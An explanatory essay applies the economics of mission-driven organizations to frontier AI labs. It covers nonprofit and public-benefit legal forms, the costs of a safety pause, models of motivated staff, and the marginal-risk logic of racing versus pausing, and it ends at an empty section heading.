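# The economics of mission-driven organizations applied to frontier AI labs

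## What economists mean by a mission-driven organization, and which AI labs claim to be one

A mission-driven organization is one whose owners, managers or staff value some outcome of its work beyond the money it earns them. Examples include charity hospitals, universities, and coffee companies that pay growers more than they have to. Several frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also describe themselves as mission-driven. Economists began studying such organizations rather late because their standard theory assumes that firms aim only to maximize profit.

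It is reasonable to start by assuming that a company pursues profit. The shareholders of a large company may disagree about politics, religion and the environment, but a larger dividend lets each of them do more for their own causes, so profit is the one goal they can all give a manager. They can also check the manager's progress in the accounts. Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that a business should increase its profits, and that a manager with a cause should support it as a private citizen. Corporate law also tends to favor profit, most visibly when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have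 breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

All of this assumes that a firm decides what to produce without regard to what its workers, managers or shareholders personally value, an assumption that the London School of Economics economist Ghatak (2026) criticizes in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*. If personal values do affect the firm's decisions, an owner who values an outcome at $10 million will give up as much as $10 million of profit to get it, but no more. A weak commitment therefore looks the same as a strong one until the owner has to give up profit to keep it. Ownership also matters, because a buyer with different values would run the same business differently. Staff who gain personally from the mission's success, whom economists call motivated agents, may work harder than their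 pay alone would explain, or accept lower pay.

### Why anyone trusts a nonprofit

Running an ordinary company generously may not be enough for an owner who cares about an outcome. Henry Hansmann's contract-failure theory of 1980 explains why in terms of the company's customers.

Families who pay for nursing home care rarely see it, and the patient may be unable to report on it. If good care costs the home $300 a day and poor care $220, and families pay $300 either way because they can't tell the difference, an owner who keeps the profit makes nothing from good care and $80 a day from poor care. (The numbers are illustrative; the structure is Ghatak's.) Families can work out that the owner gains from poor care, but a contract won't protect them, because they could never prove that the home had broken it.

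If a rule bars the owner from keeping the $80, the manager no longer has a reason to cut the care, and families have a reason to trust the home. Lawyers and economists call this rule the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, even a large one, but it must put the money back into its work rather than pay it to those who control it.

The evidence is mixed. Ghatak cites a 2003 study by Grabowski and Hirth, which found that nonprofit nursing homes did better on aspects of care that are hard to measure, as the theory predicts. He also cites Duggan's 2000 study of California, where nonprofit hospitals shifted toward more profitable and less needy patients after a reform of Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor. Managers who can't take dividends can still take high salaries and perks. An organization that can't offer investors a return also has to rely on donations,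 grants and its own earnings, which is a severe handicap for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of computer chips.

Contract-failure theory applies only partly to AI. A business that buys access to a model can test whether it writes good code, but it can't easily tell how carefully the lab checked the model for dangerous abilities. In that respect, it is like a family choosing a nursing home. However, the worst outcomes that the labs warn about would also harm people who never bought anything, as a factory's smoke does, so even perfectly informed customers would pay for too little safety. A non-distribution constraint removes the owner's gain from skimping on either nursing care or AI safety, but it doesn't determine how much a manager should spend on safety.

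### Three legal forms

Ghatak argues that the usual legal forms are too rigid. A nonprofit's manager is expected to take the social action even when it costs far more than it is worth, while an ordinary company's manager is expected to take the commercial action even when the harm to outsiders exceeds the gain. Both forms rule out what Ghatak and his co-author Tim Besley call mission integrity, which means choosing the social action when it is worth its cost and the commercial action when it is not.

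Hybrid forms are meant to allow that judgment. The one relevant to AI is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit.

| Form | Who may take the profit | Whom directors must serve | Who can enforce the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Nobody who controls it | The stated purpose | Chiefly the state attorney general |
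| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |

In Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against those of the outsiders they must also consider. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts will also accept any balance that directors strike on good information and without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The law therefore protects a board that pauses development and, in most circumstances, one that continues. *The Law of the Corporation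 as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how company law already governs AI, makes the more general point that legal form determines who has discretion over safety but not how they use it.

There is also little precedent. Few public benefit corporations trade on a stock exchange, as Ortutay notes, and the older ones, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI labs.

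### What the labs say they are for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, the Foundation holds about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The non-distribution constraint bars the Foundation's directors from taking any of this money for themselves, but how much the Foundation can spend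 on charity now depends on OpenAI's value, so it still has a financial reason to avoid a costly delay. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing without setting a date, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a public benefit corporation since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found slightly different wording in the 2021 certificate of incorporation, which gave the aim as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement." Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. A trust whose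 members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board.

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The lab belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, so no special legal form backs the mission. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but Ortutay points out that the words were not legally binding.

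Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to advance the collective understanding of the universe, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). The paper groups this with safety and the benefit of humanity as public-good aims, but it differs from the other two, and a lab could pursue it recklessly. xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation for about a year and then became an ordinary corporation. It is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

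Safe Superintelligence has the narrowest purpose of the five. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two partners in June 2024 as a private, investor-funded company. Its one goal and only product is a safe AI system far more capable than any human. The founders said their business model would insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressure. For that insulation they relied on selling nothing until the system was built, rather than on special legal forms like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

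None of the five labs states stopping AI development as its goal. Each statement of purpose assumes that someone will build the technology, and most assume that the lab itself will. A director could cite "responsible development" to support either a delay or a launch, so the wording alone doesn't show what a lab would do under pressure.

### What a pause costs

A pause is a lab's decision to stop or delay training or releasing a more capable model for safety reasons, to its own disadvantage. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic's founders told investors they keep the option to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on how long the pause lasts and what rivals do in the meantime.

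Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. A lab that holds back its next model can keep selling the current one, so a pause would put its revenue growth at risk rather than all of its revenue, but it would still have bills to pay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving any launch, a board should have its finance chief model a 90-day delay: which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash, staff pay and the forecasts it has given investors. Anthropic's computing bills are large, with $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in its filing, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

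Even so, a short pause looks affordable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) used the same filing to put the company's cash at $131 billion, before the money raised by the listing. A ninety-day pause would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't threaten its survival. A pause of a year or two could, because Anthropic signed its leases expecting sales that a lab with an aging model might not make.

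The lab's lead over its rivals is probably worth more than the lost sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to competitors unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI. If that is right, a lead grows over time, and a lab that stops for three months ends up more than three months behind. Nobody has tested this forecast, which comes from a sales document. But customers in this market do move quickly. An analyst told O'Brien that by June 2026 OpenAI appeared to be losing ChatGPT's early lead to Google and Anthropic.

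Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may also leave a lab that has stopped training them, and those who hold shares lose money if the delay lowers the share price. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, by Fan and Nguyen's count. The board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. The dispute was not about a pause, but it shows how quickly a lab could lose almost all its staff once another company had jobs ready for them.

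Anthropic also needs investors' confidence to fund its next round of computing. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back, stock analysts could write Anthropic off as slow and too safe even if it had made the right call, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Months before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors might discount the stock even without a delay, merely because the directors have a duty to weigh something besides returns. A lower share price makes raising capital more expensive, which can leave the company with fewer chips and cause it to fall behind competitors.

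Views differ on whether a lab with a safety mission would bear these costs if it judged the danger too high. One view is that it would do so more readily than an ordinary firm, because its owners and staff value safety for its own sake and will accept losses to get it. Another is that the mission gives the lab a reason to keep racing, since a careful developer does more good at the frontier than it would by leaving the frontier to careless rivals. A more pessimistic view is that growth and outside capital gradually weaken the mission, whatever the founders intended, until the lab makes decisions much like any other company.

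## The view that a safety mission makes a lab readier to pause

The optimistic view is based on the motives of the people who would decide on a pause and live with it. If a lab's managers gain less than an ordinary owner would from skimping on safety, they will probably skimp less. If its researchers care about the mission, they may stay through a pause for less money than rivals offer. Economists have modeled both effects, and each holds up well in theory. It is much less clear that they are large enough to offset the cost of a pause at a frontier lab.

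### Managers who can't keep the savings

Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests would save a company 100, but would cost the person in charge 60 in guilt and lost reputation. An owner who keeps the whole 100 skips the tests. A nonprofit's manager can't take the money home. She can spend it on a nicer office or a lighter workload, but perks like these might be worth only 40 to her, so she runs the tests. She has no more conscience than the owner, just less to gain by ignoring it. (The numbers are illustrative.)

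In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) used this idea to model why a founder would give up the right to take profits. The founder first picks a legal form, then sells the product at an agreed price, and only afterward decides how good to make it. Like the nursing home's families, customers can't enforce quality in court, but they know which legal form she chose and will pay more in advance if they expect good quality. Even a selfish founder might therefore start a nonprofit, if the higher price is worth more to her than being free to take the profits.

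The founder personally loses *k*, in conscience or reputation, for each unit of quality she withholds. A dollar of perks is worth *d* to her, which is less than a dollar. An ordinary owner keeps improving quality until the next unit would cost more than *k*. A nonprofit founder gives up only *d* for every dollar she spends on quality, so she continues until the next unit would cost more than *k*/*d*. In the example, *k* is 60 and *d* is 0.4, so the owner skips the tests if they cost more than 60, and the nonprofit's manager skips them only if they cost more than 150.

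Some evidence for this view comes from outside AI. Glaeser and Shleifer cite the economist Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes gave patients more sedatives than nonprofit homes did. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm.

Everyone can see whether a lab has released its next model, so a pause isn't hidden in the way that a sedative is. But outsiders can't see whether the lab should have released it. To them, a lab that carries on because it found no serious danger looks much like one that avoided searching too hard. The economic model is therefore relevant to pausing, if one treats a pause as a very expensive safety measure.

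A pause may be too expensive for a safety mission to outweigh. The manager in the example resists temptation up to 150 and gives in at 200; a pause costs a frontier lab far more than a round of tests. But she would presumably feel much worse about risking a catastrophe than about skipping a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Someone who believes that has a strong moral reason to pause, but nobody has measured how it compares with the expense.

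None of the five labs runs its business as a nonprofit, but the argument applies to any decision-maker who keeps less than the full gain. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so even slight moral concern should be enough for them to oppose an early launch. The company's seven co-founders have a lot to gain, but they have committed to giving away 80 percent of their wealth, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

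A founder's pledge to give away most of any profit may not protect against the temptation to act against conscience for money, because people who give money away usually care where it goes. Suppose a founder has pledged 80 of every 100 earned and would act against conscience only for a gain worth at least 60. If the founder values only the 20 kept, an offer of 100 is not enough. But if the founder values a dollar given to a favorite cause at half as much as a dollar kept, the 100 is worth 60 (20 plus half of 80), and the pledge no longer protects against the temptation.

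A wealthy nonprofit might also be less tempted to skip tests for money. Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, points out that the uses a nonprofit has for its surplus may lose their appeal faster than cash does. For example, a manager who already has a nice office gains little from the extra surplus that skipping another round of tests would bring. By that reasoning, a nonprofit as rich as the OpenAI Foundation should be willing to forgo more money. But its directors may still want more if they see the money as a way to fund good causes rather than as a perk.

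Perks may also be worth more at an AI lab than at a nursing home. Glaeser and Shleifer have in mind perks such as free meals and longer vacations, but a scientist who runs a lab may care more about a bigger computing cluster and the next discovery, and a nonprofit can spend its surplus on both. For such a person *d* could be close to 1, and the non-distribution constraint would hardly change the decision.

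### Who would pay a lab to tie its hands

The selfish founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model accepts the constraint because customers pay her to. How much they would have to pay depends on how profitable the business is.

Under the earlier numbers, if a company would earn 110 by skipping the tests, an ordinary owner who skips them comes out 50 ahead after subtracting 60 for a guilty conscience. A nonprofit's manager runs the tests, which leaves a surplus of 10 that she takes as perks worth 4 to her. Customers would have to pay 115 more for the safer product for her to do as well as the owner. If the company would earn 1,000 by skipping the tests, they would have to pay 1,450 more, because she would be giving up much more cash.

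Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's move away from running its business as a nonprofit fits their prediction. They add that committing to nonprofit status is valuable only if the founder can't collect customers' money and then convert the company to a for-profit to take the profits. American nonprofit hospitals do convert to for-profits, though under restrictions on what happens to the profits.

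A more basic problem for AI is that most of the harm would fall on people other than the customers, so customers have little reason to pay the premium at all. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of losses that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover. A business that buys coding help from Claude will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but won't pay much for a pause that protects everyone else.

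If the premium is zero, no founder in the model chooses the constraint, even if she cares about safety. She is better off as an ordinary owner, who can take the cash and still spend as much on safety as she wants. A founder might still want to bind her successors or her future self, but she would have to bear the cost herself.

Staff are a more promising source of support than customers. Glaeser and Shleifer note that employees, like customers, may prefer an employer who has less to gain from breaking its promises. Researchers also have more influence over a lab than its customers do. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He argues that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives because their formal governance is weak. All four still did their basic jobs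 reasonably well, which he credits mainly to competition. If AI labs are at all similar, a lab's willingness to pause depends heavily on what its best researchers want.

### What motivated staff save an employer

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models how much a worker's belief in the mission is worth to an employer. The employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability of success, and its disutility to the worker is *e*²/2, so each increase in effort is more tiring than the last. The employer can't observe effort, so it can only pay a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds, on top of a small fixed wage. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from the bonus, θ to a worker who shares the mission.

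The worker gains *b* + θ from success, and keeps adding effort until a little more would be too tiring to be worth it. That gives

*e* = *b* + θ.

A dollar of bonus and a dollar's worth of belief in the mission therefore produce the same effort, and the employer has to pay only for the bonus. Leaving out the fixed wage, the employer's expected gain is (π − *b*)(*b* + θ), which is what success is worth after paying the bonus, multiplied by the chance of success. The bonus that makes this as large as possible is

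*b* = (π − θ)/2,

or zero if θ is larger than π. A worker who cares more about the project than the employer does will work hard without any bonus at all.

These formulas hold only if the worker has no good alternative. If a rival is bidding, the employer has to match the worker's outside option, which is what the best alternative employer would offer. Suppose the outside option exceeds the fixed wage by *u*. After subtracting the cost of effort, a worker who stays gains *e*²/2 on top of the fixed wage, so the employer must raise the bonus until *e*²/2 equals *u*. Effort is then √(2*u*) and the bonus is √(2*u*) − θ, so greater motivation reduces what the employer has to pay but doesn't increase effort.

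The table shows both situations for a project worth 0.6 to the employer, with the fixed wage set at zero.

| Outside option | Motivation (θ) | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Strong (*u* = 0.125) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Strong (*u* = 0.125) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

A motivated worker accepts a smaller bonus than an unmotivated one and still works harder when their outside options are weak. If those options are strong, the two work equally hard, and the motivated worker costs less to employ.

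Besley and Ghatak find some support for the role of outside options in work by Arnould and colleagues on American hospitals. That work found that as managed care made the market more competitive, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. In the model, this happens when for-profit employers become able to pay more and nonprofits have to keep up. Ghatak also cites a 2021 study by Johnston and Johnston on workers who accept lower wages at mission-driven organizations.

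Frontier AI researchers have very strong outside options. Anthropic's staff cost it an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The model implies that a safety mission at a lab like this would save money on pay without making anyone work harder.

Besley and Ghatak assume that an employer can see which workers are motivated, which looks doubtful at these prices. A real lab has to ask. According to Fore, Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous forum to answering that they wouldn't be happy. A less honest candidate who wanted the money could claim not to mind.

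### Keeping researchers through a pause

The strong-outside-option case gives a rough estimate of how much money a mission saves a lab during a pause. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers stops developing more capable models for six months. Each researcher has an outside offer of $3 million a year but would give up $1 million a year to stay with the mission. The lab can therefore keep each of them for $2 million a year, and keeping them all for six months costs $1 billion instead of $1.5 billion. Kabir's figure works out to about $1.3 million a year for the average Anthropic employee, so $3 million for a sought-after researcher is plausible.

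The optimistic view is most persuasive here. The $500 million helps, but keeping the team may matter more. A lab that still has its researchers can restart quickly when the danger has passed, and its managers will find it easier to stop if they expect to be able to restart. They would be much more reluctant to pause if they expected half the team to leave in the first month.

But the savings from having loyal staff would be much smaller than the profit lost in a pause. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to figures that the research firm Sacra took from its prospectus. If revenue would otherwise have grown by the same amount in each of the next two quarters, a pause that kept it flat would cost the lab $16.2 billion in sales. Even at a 15 percent profit margin, in line with the company's adjusted operating margin in the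 third quarter, it would lose $2.4 billion in profit, nearly five times what it saved on staff.

The real loss would probably be larger, because the computing bills would continue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The value of the lead a lab loses by pausing is harder to estimate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that race to build more capable AI while safety research advances at a slower, steady rate. In one pattern the paper analyzes, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. The incentive to avoid a disaster can therefore make a firm pause even without a safety mission. Such a mission would presumably make the leader pause sooner, but a lab that follows this pattern won't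 pause while it is behind.

Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier," or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. On the optimistic view, Anthropic is close to an ideal candidate for a pause, because it has a safety mission, disinterested trustees and more than $100 billion in cash. Yet Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it won't pace the frontier alone, and that most of the plan has to apply across the industry. This counts against the view, though perhaps not by much, because Mowshowitz also thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible to investors and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

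### What the staff count as success

The outcome of the retention example depends on what the researchers believe in. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a motivated worker gains θ when the project succeeds, and a pause changes the project.

Researchers who joined to make AI safe can spend the six-month pause on safety research. They might also value the lab's mission more once the lab had shown that it would act on it. If the pause raised that value from $1 million to $1.5 million a year for each researcher, keeping all 1,000 of them would cost $750 million instead of $1.0 billion.

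Researchers who joined to build the most capable AI in the world, by contrast, would lose the work for which they accepted lower pay, so during a pause they would want at least the full $3 million a year. They might well want more, because a rival that is still training frontier models can offer them $3 million plus work they value at another $1 million. To match that, the paused lab would have to pay each of them $4 million a year, or $2.0 billion in total over the six months. That is $500 million more than it would cost to keep people who cared only about money.

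A strong sense of mission can therefore make a pause either easier or harder, and the labs' own statements are compatible with both effects. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) collects several of these statements. OpenAI's charter counts the mission as fulfilled if the company's work helps others to build safe and beneficial AI. An employee who took that literally could see a careful rival build it first without feeling that the mission had failed. Anthropic describes itself as dedicated both to building reliable systems and to researching the opportunities and risks of AI. A pause on training would stop part of the building, but most of the research could continue.

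Pay can also change what motivated people work on. Ghatak describes a worker who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker cares about both, but effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. A bonus for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. With plausible numbers (motivation of 0.4 for each task, and each unit of effort on one making the next unit on the other half a unit harder), a bonus of 0.2 doubles effort on the measured task and halves it on the other. At a lab, managers can easily measure product launches and sales, but not how hard someone searched a model for dangerous abilities.

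Rival offers for researchers force a safety-minded lab to pay more, and labs pay partly in stock, which gains value when launches go well. A researcher who holds $20 million of shares loses $4 million if a pause lowers the price by 20 percent. The prospect of that loss gives even a researcher who sincerely believes in the safety mission a reason to argue, before the decision, that the danger isn't that serious. It doesn't give anyone a reason to quit, because quitting wouldn't recover the money.

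A lab will find it hard to change a mission its staff believe in. In Besley and Ghatak's model, when outside options are weak and the employer pays a bonus, the employer's expected gain is (π + θ)²/4, where π is the value of success to the employer and θ is staff motivation. The employer therefore benefits from a change only if the sum of π and θ rises. Suppose a new policy raises π from 0.6 to 0.7, but staff dislike it and θ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The employer's expected gain drops from 0.16 to about 0.14, so it keeps the old policy. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovations that make financial sense. They also expect a donor who insists on a new mission to make an organization less productive, because people who liked the old mission lose motivation.

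This inertia is a safeguard in a lab full of people who care about safety, because investors who pushed it to launch faster would damage their own investment. But the same inertia also protects a mission to build frontier AI, so a founder who decided to stop after years of hiring people who wanted to build it would meet the same resistance.

Besley and Ghatak think the best solution is to hire people who already agree with the employer about the mission. If an employer and a worker disagree but can settle the mission in advance, the best choice in their worked example is halfway between their preferred missions. For a founder who would rather stop and engineers who want to build, that midpoint is something like careful development at the frontier, which is close to how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe what they do.

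## The view that a safety mission gives a lab a reason to keep racing

If a lab's leaders believe that someone will soon build very powerful AI whatever they do, they may think that pausing would leave someone worse to build it. The more they care about safety, the less they will then want to pause.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic make the case

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI email archives*, a compilation drawn mostly from Musk's later lawsuit). In its gentler public announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good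 outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough for its mission, and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." But it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave this promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

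Anthropic's founders used similar reasoning against OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology.

The fullest published version of the case is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argues that safety researchers need frontier models because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, and researchers need to see how the methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic thinks renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because some of the research involves looking inside the model or retraining it.

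A safety mission can give a lab a reason to have the best models without giving it a reason to sell them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. But a lab that sells nothing will struggle to pay for frontier models. OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realized in early 2017, when it was still a nonprofit, that they would need billions of dollars for computing.

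Anthropic also has a commercial argument, which it calls a "race to the top." A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If that works, Anthropic could make AI safer even if another lab wins the race.

### When a careful lab should stop

An arms dealer who sells to a dictator may say that another dealer would have made the sale anyway. This is replacement logic, the argument that refusing to do a harmful thing achieves nothing because someone else will do it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole have studied how it works in competitive markets. The labs go further than the arms dealer because they think refusing would make things worse.

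Whether they are right depends on marginal risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if the lab continues minus the chance if it pauses, with rivals' responses counted. A simple condition shows how. (The condition and its numbers are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate of the real risks.)

Let Δ be the marginal risk, *D* the size of the catastrophe, and *m* the weight that the lab puts on it. The lab would then give up *m* × *D* to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. It pauses if

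*m* × *D* × Δ > *C*,

where *C* is the private cost of pausing. If Δ is positive, a stronger mission makes a pause more likely. If Δ is negative, a stronger mission makes it less likely.

Now suppose the lab has one rival. If the lab pauses, the rival wins, and the chance of catastrophe is *r*ᵣ. If the lab continues, it wins with probability *q*, and its own system carries a lower risk, *r*ₛ. But its presence also makes everyone hurry, which adds δ to the risk no matter who wins. The chance of catastrophe if the lab continues is

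*q* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *q*) × *r*ᵣ + δ.

Subtracting *r*ᵣ gives the marginal risk:

Δ = δ − *q*(*r*ᵣ − *r*ₛ).

Suppose the lab has a 30 percent chance of winning, its rival's system carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, its own carries 10 percent, and the extra hurry adds 2 percentage points whichever lab wins. The chance of catastrophe is 19 percent if the lab continues and 20 percent if it pauses, so Δ is −0.01. A lab that would pay $1 trillion to prevent a certain catastrophe should therefore keep racing even if it loses up to $10 billion, while a company that cared only about profit would quit rather than take any loss. A lab that cared twice as much about preventing catastrophe should accept a loss of up to $20 billion.

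If the hurry adds 5 percentage points instead of 2, the chance of catastrophe when the lab continues is 22 percent, and Δ is +0.02. With the same values as before, the first lab should now give up as much as $20 billion to pause, and the more devoted one as much as $40 billion.

Other changes also reverse the sign:

| Case | δ | *q* | Own risk | Rival's risk | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
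| Starting case | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| The lab hurries everyone more | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| The lab is unlikely to win | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| The lab is only slightly more careful | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.005 |
| The rival is equally careful | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it makes sense when the rival is just as careful, because competing would only add time pressure.

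A lab that is unlikely to win can drop out, or it can try to catch up so that its carefulness matters more. When Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, his co-founder Greg Brockman replied that the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI," according to emails that OpenAI published. Catching up raises *q*, but it probably also raises δ, because the leaders then have a closer competitor to worry about.

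Nobody has measured δ, and the effect of an extra lab in models of a race depends on their assumptions. The history suggests δ isn't trivial. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives* argues that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk, afraid of what Google would do with AI, backed OpenAI. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other systems that it described as advancing the frontier.

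A successful race to the top would lower δ. If a lab's presence adds 5 points of risk through haste, but rivals copy its safety methods and that removes 3 points, the net effect is back to 2 points and the lab should continue. So it matters a great deal whether rivals copy anything. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that the company's essay doesn't discuss this, and asks why other labs would pay attention to safety work that Anthropic publishes.

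The calculation so far also assumes that the rival carries on alone when the lab pauses. Suppose instead that the pause might lead to a general pause, which would cut the risk to 8 percent. In the starting case, pausing becomes the safer choice if the chance of a general pause is above about 8 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that rivals would ignore a pause could therefore still have a reason to try it, though a weak one. At those odds Δ is only +0.002, so the lab that would pay $1 trillion to prevent a certain catastrophe should give up no more than $2 billion for the attempt.

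### If nobody can make AI safe

The case for racing also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing methods are close to sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

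A careful lab's win does the most good in an intermediate scenario. In an optimistic scenario, its rivals' systems would probably be safe too. In a pessimistic one, its own system would be about as dangerous as theirs, so *r*ᵣ − *r*ₛ would be close to zero and the lab would mainly be adding to the rush. This is awkward for Anthropic, whose essay says developers should always act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

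Anthropic answers that in a pessimistic scenario its job would be to collect evidence of the danger and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. That could justify staying at the frontier. Suppose every lab's system carries a 90 percent risk, a worldwide halt would reduce it to 10 percent, and the lab's presence adds 2 points if there is no halt. The lab would then have to raise the chance of a halt by only about 2.4 percentage points to offset the risk it adds.

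That is a low bar for an organization whose warnings people would take seriously, but a lab may not be very convincing if it warns others to stop while it continues. The essay promised public commitments to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if safety standards could be met. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Fear of who wins

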